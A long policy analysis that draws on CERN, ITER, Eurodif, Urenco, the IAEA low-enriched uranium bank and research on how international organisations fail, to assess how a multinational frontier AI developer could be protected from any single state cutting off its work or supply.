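Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member, and took part through a cooperation agreement. The Council suspended its observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. The agreement renewed automatically every five years unless one side gave six months' notice, and in June 2022 the Council announced that it intended to let the agreement expire (CERN, 2022). It confirmed the decision in December 2023, and cooperation ended with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024 (CERN, 2023).

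CERN could easily replace Russia's money, but replacing its scientists was harder. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) puts Russia's planned contributions at 2.3 million francs a year for running the experiments, plus 50 million over time in parts for the upgrades. About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the war. Many lived near Geneva on visas that depended on their CERN posts. About 90 found employers in Europe or the United States and could stay. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave, but kept their access to the data for a year so that they could finish their theses.

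CERN's Council decided not to end its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international organisation in Dubna, near Moscow, with 16 member countries. Limits from March 2022 still apply (CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*). Existing projects continue, but CERN and JINR can't start new ones, and only scientists who were already involved can take part.

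Critics say that the Dubna institute is international mostly in name. Russia supplies nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its staff. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on a CERN experiment, told Physics Today that the Dubna institute collaborates with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions. Supporters of the agreement want to keep a channel open for after the war, so the institute's legal form is probably only part of the reason for the exception. Still, its physicists kept access that colleagues at Russian national institutes lost, because their employer formally belongs to sixteen states.

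No single state could have ended or preserved Russia's participation in CERN. CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) lists a simple majority as the rule for the decision on Dubna. An AI developer with CERN's voting rules would protect its members from any one government, but access for a user in a non-member country would depend on the majority's view of that country.

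### Who pays for the next collider?

The LHC will reach the end of its life in 2041. Its proposed successor, the Future Circular Collider, needs a new tunnel about 91 kilometres long and would start operating in 2047. In May 2026 the Council named it the preferred next project and asked CERN's management for a "financially feasible funding plan" so that the Council can decide by 2028. The Council will also consider public consultations in France and Switzerland (CERN, 2026).

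The Future Circular Collider would cost about €16 billion. Banks (2026), in *CERN accepts $1bn in private cash towards Future Circular Collider*, reports that CERN's members would pay at least two-thirds of the construction cost. In May 2024 Germany's research ministry, BMBF (2024), called the collider "not affordable" and the financing plan "extremely vague". Research Professional News' *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe's nuclear research organisation* put Germany's expected contribution at €4 billion to €5 billion and reported that three other members were undecided. In October 2026 CERN's Director-General, Mark Thomson, was still making the case for the collider to governments in the Financial Times, according to WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026).

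In December 2025 donors pledged €860 million, the first private gift for a major CERN project. The donors include the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, the businessmen John Elkann and Xavier Niel, and a fund of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. The pledge covers about 5% of the project's price. The Convention allows gifts only if their conditions fit CERN's purposes, and donors get no vote. But a pledge tied to one machine gives that machine an advantage over its rivals, and the members may find the money hard to turn down.

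Germany cannot veto CERN's next collider. The Convention lets a member stay in CERN without joining every programme, so the others could build it without Germany. They would have to cover Germany's share of the cost, though, and few people expect them to. The Council's rule of one vote per member therefore protects CERN's present work from any single state much better than it protects the next collider.

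A national project can end more abruptly than an international one. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, after the US government had spent about $2 billion on it (Canelli 2026, *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*). To stop a CERN machine in the same way, several of CERN's 25 governments would have to abandon it together.

### How ITER got its members and its site

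ITER grew out of a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva. It is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold hydrogen gas so hot that its atoms fuse and release energy. The United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia), Europe and Japan designed it together during the 1990s.

In 1998 Congress refused to keep funding a reactor that would cost around $10 billion, and the United States left ITER. The other three partners redesigned the machine at about half the cost. The United States returned in 2003, when China and South Korea also joined, and India followed at the end of 2005. The project survived the loss of its richest partner, but construction had not begun, so the remaining partners could still shrink the design.

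The partners then argued over the site. Russia and China supported Europe's offer of Cadarache in southern France, while the United States and South Korea supported Japan's offer of Rokkasho in the north of its main island. After about eighteen months of deadlock, Japan gave way in June 2005 in exchange for 20% of the staff posts, extra industrial contracts, European money for fusion research in Japan and the post of first Director-General. As host, Europe also pays far more than any other member, covering about 45% of the construction while the other six cover about 9% each.

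The seven ITER members signed the treaty in Paris on 21 November 2006. An American diplomatic cable about the ceremony, published in Scoop's *Cablegate*, gave the cost as about $10 billion and 2015 as the date by which the reactor was expected to be working.

### Seven vetoes and seven purchasing agencies

Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), the members try to reach consensus. If they can't, votes are weighted by contribution, but many matters need unanimity, including the total budget, the cost shares, the choice of Director-General and the admission of new members. Any of the seven members can therefore block the budget increases needed when the machine costs more than planned. Decisions about safety and licensing also need Europe's agreement, because Europe is the host.

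ITER's members make most of their contributions in kind, as parts and services. Each member has a purchasing body, called a domestic agency, that orders parts from the member's own industry and sends them to France. Governments like this system because the money is spent at home and their companies learn to build fusion reactors. Parts for a single section of the reactor can therefore come from several continents. Hoist Magazine describes one section that combines Japanese magnets, Indian shielding and a Russian port (an opening for instruments), assembled with Korean tools and European cranes.

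The Director-General is responsible for the reactor but does not sign most of the contracts for it. If a company delivers late, the Director-General has to go through the government that hired it. An independent assessment in 2013 severely criticised how the project was managed. When Bernard Bigot became Director-General in 2015, he insisted on a central reserve fund and a board where he and the heads of the agencies could settle problems quickly. Both helped, but the agencies kept the contracts.

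The system also makes the real cost hard to know, because members promise parts with an agreed value and need not tell one another what they actually spent. The usual figure is €20 billion (Dalton, 2022, *€20 Billion Project Faces Delays*), but in 2018 the US Department of Energy estimated $65 billion, which ITER disputed.

### The French regulator's hold

ITER is an international organisation with immunity, but its treaty requires it to obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation, licensing and the environment. A separate clause provides that its immunity does not affect this duty. France lists the reactor as nuclear installation number 174.

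In 2013 the French nuclear safety authority, ASN, set several points at which ITER would have to stop and ask for approval. One came before the welding of the first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber at the centre of the reactor. ITER applied on 1 February 2021, and ASN had a year to answer. It replied a week before the deadline, in a letter of 25 January 2022 (*Iter INB no 174*, 2022). World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator* reports that ASN refused approval and that engineers regard this welding as irreversible.

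ITER's *Tokamak assembly hold point* lists ASN's concerns. ASN wanted new calculations to show that the concrete slab under the reactor could carry the building's real weight in extreme conditions, and a better explanation of the radiation levels staff would face. It also wanted proof that the welding would work, because the first two sections were not quite the right shape where they met. It later asked for an entirely new file with the finished design.

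ITER described such exchanges with the regulator as a normal part of the process. But in November 2022 it announced that cooling pipes on the heat shields had cracked from corrosion and that the misshapen sections also needed repair. The new Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, said a section already in the reactor pit would have to be removed (World Nuclear News, *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*). If the regulator had given approval on time, ITER might have welded together sections that it then had to take apart.

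The regulator had good reasons, and nobody has seriously accused France of using safety rules to gain an advantage over the other members. Still, one country's officials stopped the main work on a reactor that belongs to seven members, and the others could not outvote them. A country hosting an AI developer would want similar safety powers, and it would be hard to write a treaty that allowed honest inspections but prevented political ones, because the two might look the same for months.

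### The latest schedule, and who may leave

The plan that ITER's members approved in 2016 scheduled its first plasma for 2025. In July 2024 Barabaschi presented a new plan, under which research would start in 2034 and experiments with the real fuel, deuterium and tritium, in 2039. It would cost about €5 billion more. ITER blames the pandemic, the difficulty of making first-of-a-kind parts, and problems fitting them together. Repairs have gone well since. Slides from April 2025, *Machine Assembly ITER Core*, record that crews assembled one section in just over six months, three times as fast as the first.

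Since October 2017, the ITER treaty has let any member except the host give notice of withdrawal. A departing member still owes its full share of the construction cost, and if it leaves once the reactor is running, it also owes a share of the dismantling cost. This is stricter than CERN's rule, but no court could easily make a government pay. Governments can also stay and stop paying. In December 2007, two months after the treaty took effect, the US Congress cut that year's ITER funding from about $160 million to about $11 million. Congress later restored the funding, and the gap did little damage because the project was so far behind schedule.

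Russia has stayed in ITER. A large Russian magnet left St Petersburg by ship in November 2022, nine months into the war, and the Russian-made reactor port that Hoist Magazine mentions was placed in the reactor pit in 2025. CERN's members can vote by a two-thirds majority to expel a state that breaks its obligations. ITER's treaty has no expulsion clause, so the other six members could remove Russia only by rewriting the treaty, which needs Russia's consent. They also needed Russia's parts. Russia could block the next budget increase, but it has continued to cooperate, probably because ITER is one of the few big Western-hosted projects still open to it.

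Unless its members extend it, the ITER treaty will expire before the reactor has done most of its work. It runs for 35 years, until October 2042, with the last five years set aside for shutting down. On the new schedule, the main experiments would begin only three years before the treaty expires. The seven members can extend it by up to ten years, but they must agree unanimously at least six years before it expires, so by October 2036. Any one of them will then be able to end ITER by voting no, without paying anything for leaving.

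### The single-state test

Running CERN's existing machines and giving physicists the data is the equivalent of an AI developer's service, and building the next collider is the equivalent of training a new model. ITER has no service yet, so the table shows only what would happen to its construction. All the entries are estimates except the one for Russia's exit from CERN.

| State that stops cooperating | CERN's machines and data | CERN's next collider | ITER's construction |
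|---|---|---|---|
| France | Machines stop within a day; copies of the data survive abroad | Ends | Stops |
| Switzerland | Machines stop within days; copies of the data survive abroad | Ends | Little effect |
| Germany | Continue on a smaller budget after one to two years | Probably ends, or shrinks | Little effect, since it pays through Europe's joint share |
| United States | Continue, but upgrades suffer | Loses a possible contributor | Years of delay for any missing parts |
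| Russia | Continued after 2024 | Little effect | Delay for any missing parts |

No single state except CERN's two hosts could stop its existing work. The United States is not a member, but American laboratories are making many of the focusing magnets for the LHC's upgrade. If the United States banned their export, CERN would have to make its own. It already makes similar magnets, so the ban would delay the upgrade by years but not end it.

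ITER depends on more states, but this dependence shrinks every year. A member can use undelivered parts as leverage over the others, but it loses that leverage once the parts are installed. If members paid in cash every year instead, they would always keep this leverage. In-kind contributions would do less to reduce members' leverage over an AI developer, because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years. If the United States contributed chips, its leverage would weaken with each delivery and return with each new generation.

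ITER's treaty also shows how little supplier states will promise. Under one clause, no member has to transfer "material, equipment or technology" in breach of its own export controls. All seven members, including the United States and China, insisted on keeping that freedom even for a peaceful joint project. According to the European Commission, the six parties other than the United States adopted the report on a joint immunities agreement. The United States instead gives ITER immunity that it can revoke, under a 1945 US law.

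### What depends on the work being open, slow and non-commercial

CERN's rules of one vote per state, contributions based on national income and a year's notice before leaving would suit an AI developer as well as a physics laboratory. People who call for a "CERN for AI" often have these rules in mind, and the rules have kept any one member from taking control for seventy years. But they have rarely been tested, because CERN's members have seldom had much to fight over.

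CERN is protected mainly by its openness. Since everyone gets the results, no member can gain by keeping them from the others, and a host that seized the laboratory would gain very little. An AI developer could get the same protection by publishing its model weights, but it could then neither charge much for access nor keep the model from criminals. CERN doesn't have the problem with criminals, who have no use for measurements of the Higgs boson. ITER offers a middle course. Each member that makes an invention for the project has to give the others a free and irrevocable licence to use it in publicly funded fusion research. A developer could likewise give each member a copy of the weights to keep, though each copy would have to be guarded.

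Slowness has helped both organisations. ITER's start has slipped from 2015 to 2034, and none of its seven members has left. If CERN loses a member and its funding, the remaining members have twelve to twenty-four months to adjust their plans for a machine that will run for decades. The same period would cover most of the useful life of a frontier AI model. If an AI developer ran even one year late, its members could buy a better model elsewhere.

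The absence of a market matters most for ITER. Rivals such as the United States, China and Russia could share the work because no one expected to sell fusion power for decades. That is starting to change, as investors have put billions of dollars into private fusion companies and China is building its own tokamak, which it hopes to finish years before ITER. If fusion becomes a business while the seven members are still deciding whether to extend the treaty, some may prefer to keep their best engineers and newest magnets at home.

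A frontier AI developer would be in that position from its first day, and its models would also have military uses. CERN can promise to have nothing to do with military work because a particle collider is of no use to an army. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's, so the developer's member states would have a military reason to want control of it, a reason CERN's members have never had.

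## Have states ever been guaranteed supply of a sensitive technology?

Governments have long had a military reason to guard uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to 3–5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for a bomb, and the same machines can do both. The few states that own such machines prefer to sell fuel and keep the technology to themselves, and their customers worry that the sales may stop.

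States have tried several ways round this problem. Iran bought a share in a French enrichment plant. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands built enrichment plants together. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate, keeps a reserve of enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose suppliers fail to deliver.

### Iran's share in Eurodif

Eurodif, a uranium enrichment venture, dates from 1973. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* lists its partners as Belgium, France, Iran, Italy and Spain. France built and ran the plant on its own territory, and the others put in money and expected enriched uranium in return. In 1974 the Shah of Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion for the plant. The loan would have entitled Iran to buy 10% of the output. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million towards future deliveries.

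Iran broke the arrangement first. The plant opened in 1979, but after that year's revolution the new government had no interest in nuclear power, so it cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. It then asked for repayment of the $1 billion loan that was meant to give Iran leverage over France. France replied that Iran owed money for the orders it had cancelled, and French companies asked the courts to freeze the loan repayments. *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (2021), a law report, covers a ruling of April 1982. Two years later France's highest civil court held that a foreign state's immunity need not protect money tied to the commercial deal in dispute. The loan had given French creditors leverage over Iran instead.

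France and Iran settled at the end of 1991. Iran got $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, and the French firms received compensation. By then Iran again wanted uranium under the old contract, but France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran.

Iran remained a shareholder throughout, but its shares did not carry a right to fuel. That right came from the supply contract, which could end while Iran kept its shares. The shares also gave Iran little influence, because it held them through Sofidif, a holding company that was 60% French and 40% Iranian. According to a report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, Sofidif held 25% of Eurodif, France another 28%, Italy 25%, and Belgium and Spain 11% each. Iran's stake was therefore 10%. But France, as Sofidif's majority owner, could normally decide how Sofidif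 voted, so it controlled 53% of Eurodif when its own shares were included.

The plant also operated under French law alone, and the foreign partners had no access to the technology. Iran could not have outvoted France, collected the uranium without French permission or used the technology to build its own plant.

According to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007), Iran still owned 40% of Sofidif, but under the 1991 settlement it had no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium. France was also blocking Iran's dividends because the United Nations had imposed sanctions on Iran's atomic energy organisation.

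When Russia offered Iran a share in an enrichment plant on Russian soil in the mid-2000s, Iranian officials cited Eurodif to argue that foreign suppliers were unreliable and that Iran had to make its own fuel. The argument was partly one of convenience, since Iran had started looking for enrichment technology in the mid-1980s, before France refused to deliver, but the French refusal did support it.

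### Urenco's three governments

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970. All three had been developing gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin fast enough to separate uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. The treaty pooled this work and led to a joint company, Urenco. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of it today, and two German electricity companies own the rest.

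A Joint Committee supervises Urenco. It has one representative from each government and decides unanimously on safeguards against military use, on security rules and on the terms for dealing with other countries. Urenco's managers run the business within those limits.

Each partner also has a plant on its own territory: Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands and, since 1985, Gronau in Germany. These plants protect the partners better than their votes do. If Britain fell out with Germany and the Netherlands, they could not switch off Capenhurst, and British engineers know how to run it. Urenco would therefore pass the first half of the single-state test for its owners. Expansion would be harder, because the centrifuges come from a separate firm, Enrichment Technology Company, and the French company Areva bought half of it under a 2003 deal.

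The rule that no member can decide alone protects members from one another, but customers outside the three countries are much less secure, since they have no vote and any one of the governments can block an export. In 1978 Urenco was due to supply fuel for reactors that West Germany was selling to Brazil. Britain and West Germany agreed, but the Dutch parliament held up the contract for months because it wanted tighter controls on the plutonium the reactors would produce.

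Under the same rule, a frontier AI developer with a dozen members, each able to veto exports, would be a less reliable supplier to a country outside the group than a single friendly government.

The Treaty of Almelo also requires the governments to protect classified information to a common standard, and forbids them to use the shared technology to help a state without nuclear weapons get them. At the time, this also ruled out a West German or Dutch bomb. When France replaced the old Eurodif plant, it bought Urenco-type centrifuges as a "black box", meaning that French staff run the machines but don't learn how to make them.

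### What A. Q. Khan took

These rules came too late or worked too badly to stop Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In 1972 he joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. In the autumn of 1974, a few months after India's first nuclear test, he spent about two weeks at Almelo translating German documents on a new centrifuge. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copies of Dutch and German designs and a list of the companies that made the parts.

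A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict two years later because he had not properly received the summons. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Iran's first centrifuges were derived from a Dutch design. Iran began buying from the network in 1987, while it was in dispute with France over Eurodif.

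Joint development caused only part of this. The Dutch designs would have been in the Netherlands anyway, and the firm in Amsterdam was careless about what it let Khan see. But German documents were at Almelo, and needed translating, because three countries were working together. Such a project is only as secure as its weakest partner or subcontractor, and all the partners lose when one fails. The three countries had no common police force or court, so Khan's prosecution depended on the Dutch authorities.

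Theft might do more harm with AI. Pakistan had to spend years buying parts and building a plant before it could use the centrifuge drawings that A. Q. Khan stole, and it often bought from European suppliers whom governments could have stopped. Someone who stole an AI model's weights would need only enough computers to run the model.

### A reserve that belongs to no state

The IAEA's fuel bank is an attempt to guarantee supply without spreading the technology. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which is too weak for a bomb but enough for one full core of a typical large reactor. The idea revived in 2006, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American group, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett on condition that others gave $100 million.

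The rest of the money came mainly from the United States ($49.5 million) and the European Union (€25 million). Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates promised $10 million each and Norway $5 million, according to Rauf (2015), who coordinated the IAEA's work on the project until 2012. Kazakhstan provides the site for one euro a year. The IAEA (2019) put the total at $150 million and expected it to cover 20 years.

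Many developing countries feared that a guaranteed supply would become an excuse for telling them not to enrich uranium themselves. According to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*, supporters dropped any such condition and wrote into the plan that countries kept all their rights. The IAEA's board, which has 35 member governments, approved the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none. Six countries abstained, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, and Pakistan was absent.

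#### Who decides on a release

The IAEA's director general decides whether a country may buy from the agency's uranium bank and keeps the board informed. A sale must meet five conditions. Exceptional circumstances must have disrupted the fuel supply of a nuclear power plant, and the country must be unable to get uranium on the market or from another government. It must have an agreement that opens its nuclear activities to IAEA inspection. The latest inspection report must have found no diversion of declared nuclear material, and the board must not be considering any problem with inspections in that country. The buyer pays the full cost of refilling the bank, may use the uranium only for power reactor fuel, and can't enrich it further or pass it on without the IAEA's consent.

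No single government has a veto under these rules. A government could accuse a country of breaking them, but Harvey points out in *From Theory to Reality* that a majority of the board could reject a false accusation. But the bank does not help a country that the board itself distrusts. Iran, whose experience with Eurodif is the usual argument for such a reserve, would not have qualified in the years when it complained most loudly, because its case was before the board.

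The IAEA also had to keep the countries that supplied the uranium from controlling it afterwards. Governments often sell nuclear material on condition that the buyer asks permission before passing it on. Some wanted the same right over the bank's stock, which would have let a supplier block the bank from providing fuel to customers the supplier had already refused. Rauf recounts that the IAEA insisted on buying only uranium free of conditions that conflicted with the bank's purpose. An AI developer that bought chips under the new American licence rules would be subject to the kind of continuing supplier control that the IAEA refused to accept.

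#### Getting the uranium in and out

Kazakhstan can't lawfully search, seize or restrict the uranium in the IAEA's bank there. Under the host agreement (Republic of Kazakhstan, *On the ratification of the Agreement*, 2016), the IAEA owns the uranium, which is exempt from national export bans. Kazakhstan must treat the bank's needs for electricity and other services as equal to those of its most important government institutions. If the bank has to leave because Kazakhstan broke the agreement, Kazakhstan pays for the move. Three arbitrators settle disputes, and if either side fails to appoint one, the president of the International Court of Justice does so.

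This is a better contract than most hosts would sign, and an AI developer could copy much of it. But if the host blocked a train, an arbitrator couldn't get it through. The host can also end its promise lawfully, because the agreement runs for ten years from January 2017 and renews automatically unless one side gives a year's notice.

Kazakhstan has no seaport, which could have let its neighbours block shipments. The IAEA therefore signed transit agreements with both Russia and China, so that neither should be able to trap the uranium alone. Russia's state nuclear company promised in June 2015 that the cargo would be immune from any interference. The first delivery used the Russian route, travelling from France to Russia by ship and then by train, and took more than four weeks. The second batch, Kazakh uranium enriched at a Russian plant, arrived in December 2019 and completed the stock.

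Getting the uranium out of Kazakhstan would take longer, because the IAEA has to give Kazakhstan 90 days' notice of any export. Another country then has to turn the uranium into fuel rods. Power companies can tolerate these delays because they refuel a reactor only every year or two and order well in advance. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, had no time to prepare in June 2026.

#### Has anyone used it?

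The plant that stores the uranium says no country has asked for it, The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports. But the IAEA had described the bank in its planning as "designed to be used rarely". The store is in good order, and Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025) records that an IAEA team was pleased with it that September, though this is the operator's own account.

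The commercial market has worked well enough that no state has needed a last resort, even after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and several European countries looked for alternatives to Russian fuel. Those countries mostly had trouble getting finished fuel assemblies for Russian-designed reactors, which the bank doesn't hold. The promise is therefore untested, and nobody can know whether Kazakhstan or Russia would keep its word if a powerful state objected to the buyer.

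### Promises without a stockpile

Other guarantees rely more on one state's word. Russia keeps its own reserve of 120 tonnes of uranium at Angarsk in Siberia. The IAEA's director general decides on releases, but Russia owns the uranium and would have to hand it over. Britain proposed an "enrichment bond", in which supplier governments promise in advance to approve exports whenever the IAEA confirms that the buyer meets the conditions. The IAEA's board approved the idea in March 2011.

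A government could still break such a promise, and Harvey notes that no court could punish it. But once the IAEA had certified the buyer, a refusal to supply would look plainly political. That might restrain a government that cares about its reputation as a supplier, though it probably would not have restrained the US government in June 2026. A similar bond for AI chips would be easy to sign but also easy to break, because no court could punish a breach.

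Germany made the most far-reaching proposal in 2008. A country would cede its sovereign and administrative rights over a piece of land to the IAEA, which would license and inspect an enrichment plant there and control its exports. A company owned by interested states would run the plant, using centrifuges whose workings only the supplier knew. The host state would have had almost no role, at least in law. Nobody built the plant, and Harvey thought that such a large new role for the IAEA was a distant prospect and would start a major debate on its board.

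### Who could refuse, and what the refused party could do

| Arrangement | Who could refuse | Who did | What the refused party could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran in Eurodif | France, as host and controlling owner | France, after Iran had itself cancelled in 1979 | Claim its loan back, which took over a decade and brought no fuel |
| Partners in Urenco | No partner could stop another's plant | Nobody | Keep running the plant on its own soil |
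| Urenco's outside customers | Any of the three governments | The Netherlands delayed Brazil's contract in 1978 | Negotiate or find another seller |
| Buyers from the IAEA bank | The director general under the rules; Kazakhstan by breaking them | Nobody, since no one has asked | Appeal to the board; the IAEA could take Kazakhstan to arbitration |

The Urenco partners had the most secure supply because they held working plants and knew how to run them. Iran had invested as a partner but was in practice a customer. A country that funds a joint AI developer and receives only shares and an account would be in Iran's position, even if the treaty called it a partner.

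### Fuel keeps, but a model falls behind

Rauf notes that enriched uranium does not deteriorate in storage. A reactor that could use it in 2019 can still use it decades later, so the IAEA could fill its store once and wait. A stored AI model would also still run, and for many tasks it would remain as useful as when it was stored. But if frontier models kept improving, after a year or so the store's members could get an equally capable open-weight model for free.

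A model bank would therefore need a new deposit for each generation of models, and the deposits would have to come from the developers whose government the members were worried about. That government could stop the next deposit with a letter. The bank would protect existing service for a while but would not help meet the second half of the single-state test.

A model is easier to stockpile than reactor fuel in one way, because using it does not deplete it. The bank's 90 tonnes of uranium can resupply one power station, whereas any number of members could run the same weights at once if they had the computers. Keeping copies in several countries could also avoid the bank's dependence on a single host. Guarding the copies would be harder, though, because inspectors can count and weigh cylinders of uranium, but a count would not reveal that someone had copied a file.

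The fuel bank can also be small because many companies sell enriched uranium. China, France, Russia, the United States and Urenco all sell it commercially. The market supplies more than 380 reactor reloads a year, and the bank holds roughly three. The most likely emergency is that one country falls out with its supplier while everyone else goes on buying. AI has far fewer alternative suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) counts between one and three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment. The directive of June 2026 took Fable 5 away from every customer at once. A reserve for such an emergency would need enough computers to serve all its members at the same time.

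## How often are international organisations captured, starved or abandoned?

Eurodif and the fuel bank are only two cases, and others could support a more pessimistic or more optimistic view. Political scientists have counted 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, of which 218, or 39%, no longer existed in 2015. The count covers bodies with at least three member states, a permanent office, and regular meetings and budgets.

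### How they die

Nearly half of the 218 organisations that died were replaced by a successor (28%) or merged into another body (19%). Members formally dissolved 27%, and another 22% were counted as dead after at least ten years without any activity. The average age at death was 23, and half died within 20 years of being founded.

International organisations tend to end around wars and political upheavals. At least a quarter of existing organisations ended in the 1930s, and again in the 1940s. The rate was 5% in the 1980s and rose to 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War. A survival analysis, which compares how long different kinds of organisation last, shows that regional bodies in Europe were about seven times as likely to end as those with worldwide membership. Organisations with many members lasted longer than small ones. Technical and scientific bodies were the most likely to survive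 and security bodies the least, though the result for security bodies holds only if an organisation with a successor isn't counted as having ended.

An AI developer owned by a dozen middle powers would be new, small and closed to most countries, and international organisations with these features tend to be shorter-lived. Its work would be technical, but governments would argue over it as they argue over security. Groups of countries formed around one product were also fragile. The Union of Banana Exporting Countries, for example, lasted from 1974 to 1996.

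The European Commission of the Danube was founded in 1856 to keep the lower river open to ships. It collected dues from ships, could borrow from private lenders, ran its own vessels and police, and issued binding rules without asking each member. It was one of only three European organisations to survive the First World War, and it lasted until 1939. But after the war the victors expelled Russia, Germany, Austria and Turkey. Its vital service and independent income kept the commission going but did not protect those members.

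Large organisations seldom die. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies 21 such cases since 1815.

### Open but not working

Many organisations that survive do very little. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) examined 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, all of which aimed at free trade among their members or something more ambitious. It classed an organisation as dead in any year when the standard yearbook of international organisations left it out or called it inactive. An organisation was a "zombie" if it still met but its members traded less with one another than their wealth, distance and shared history would predict. It was alive if it met and trade reached the predicted level. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

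Organisations were more often alive when their staff had real power over policy and their office was somewhere that good staff wanted to live. Gray measured each city's appeal by the hardship pay that the US State Department attaches to it. The founders of CARICOM, the Caribbean trade organisation, put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, to honour the country's prime minister. Guyana was fairly prosperous then, but poverty and violent crime later made it hard to fill senior posts.

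Governments that expect an organisation to fail might deliberately give it weak staff and put it in an unattractive city, in which case neither would have caused the failure. Gray thinks states are unlikely to pay for an organisation they expect to be useless, and CARICOM's history is consistent with this. The measure of success is crude, though. For example, ECOWAS, in West Africa, did little for trade but built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping force.

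In a later policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's current meetings and activities with its past ones, to tell a temporary lull from a decline. Governments could judge a frontier AI developer more simply, by comparing its models with the best on the market. A zombie developer would keep its staff, budget and annual summit, but people in its member states would use other developers' models.

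### Independence on paper and in practice

Lall (2023), in *Making International Institutions Work*, studied 54 institutions, including the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Food Programme. He measured their performance with ratings by five donor governments and a joint network of donors. He measured their independence from member states with seven indicators, such as whether staff propose policies and draft the budget, whether governing bodies decide by majority, and how much of the money comes from non-government sources.

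Lall scored each institution twice, once from its founding rules and once from how it worked in practice, using its accounts and a survey of officials. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). In almost half of the institutions, the governing body was supposed to decide by majority vote but actually waited until everyone agreed.

Only independence in practice was associated with good performance ratings. A rise of one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) in independence in practice would move a middle-ranked institution to the 74th percentile for performance, while the same rise in independence on paper would move it to the 52nd.

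Lall's earlier article, *Beyond Institutional Design*, explains why the rules matter so little. Governments create an organisation for a shared purpose, but when circumstances change, each is tempted to use it for its own ends. No central authority enforces the rules against a powerful member. The 2023 book finds that institutions stayed independent mainly through partnerships with charities, businesses and other outside bodies, which had reasons to defend them, and by doing work that governments found hard to supervise.

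Independence may improve an institution's performance, but governments may also leave an institution alone because it performs well. Lall tried to separate these effects and found both, with the first stronger, but he accepts that his sample is too varied to settle the question fully. The performance ratings also came from rich donor governments, which may prefer institutions that suit them. But different donors' ratings agreed moderately well with one another, and with surveys that included opinion in developing countries.

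A frontier AI developer would be very hard for outsiders to supervise, so on Lall's account its staff would start with a good deal of independence. Members might not tolerate that independence in an organisation whose models could break into their banks.

### How members steer an organisation

An organisation can last a long time, earn good ratings and still serve one member's interests. The clearest evidence comes from lending. Ten of the fifteen members of the United Nations Security Council hold temporary, two-year seats. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009), which used data on 191 countries from 1951 to 2004, found that countries with a temporary seat were more likely to have a loan programme from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and that their programmes came with fewer conditions. A companion paper on the World Bank by the same researchers found that council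 members received more projects, but not larger loans.

A two-year seat changes little about a country's economy, so the most likely explanation is that its vote had become valuable to the United States and the other big shareholders. This study is closer to an experiment than the others, because many seats rotate within regions. The World Bank earns much of its own income, but that evidently didn't stop its shareholders from influencing it.

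Members can influence an organisation through its appointments. The World Bank's president has always been an American, and the IMF's managing director has always been a European. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) found that UN aid to a country rose by 8% while it held a seat, mostly through the children's agency UNICEF, whose heads had all been American. Where appointments need every member's agreement, one state can also stop a service by blocking them. The United States blocked the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body for more than two years, and in December 2019 the body lost the ability to hear new cases as a result.

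Earmarking means giving money for a named purpose. In the early 2020s, members' fixed dues covered less than a fifth of the WHO's budget, so donors largely decided which of its programmes could go ahead. The Carnegie Endowment says the second Trump administration prefers targeted, conditional funding because it leaves international officials less discretion. If a member of an AI developer paid only for cyber-defence, it would influence what the next model was good at.

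Control of procurement is harder to see in large samples, but it is clear in earlier cases. American firms won nearly all of Intelsat's first contracts, and ITER's director still can't give orders to most of ITER's suppliers.

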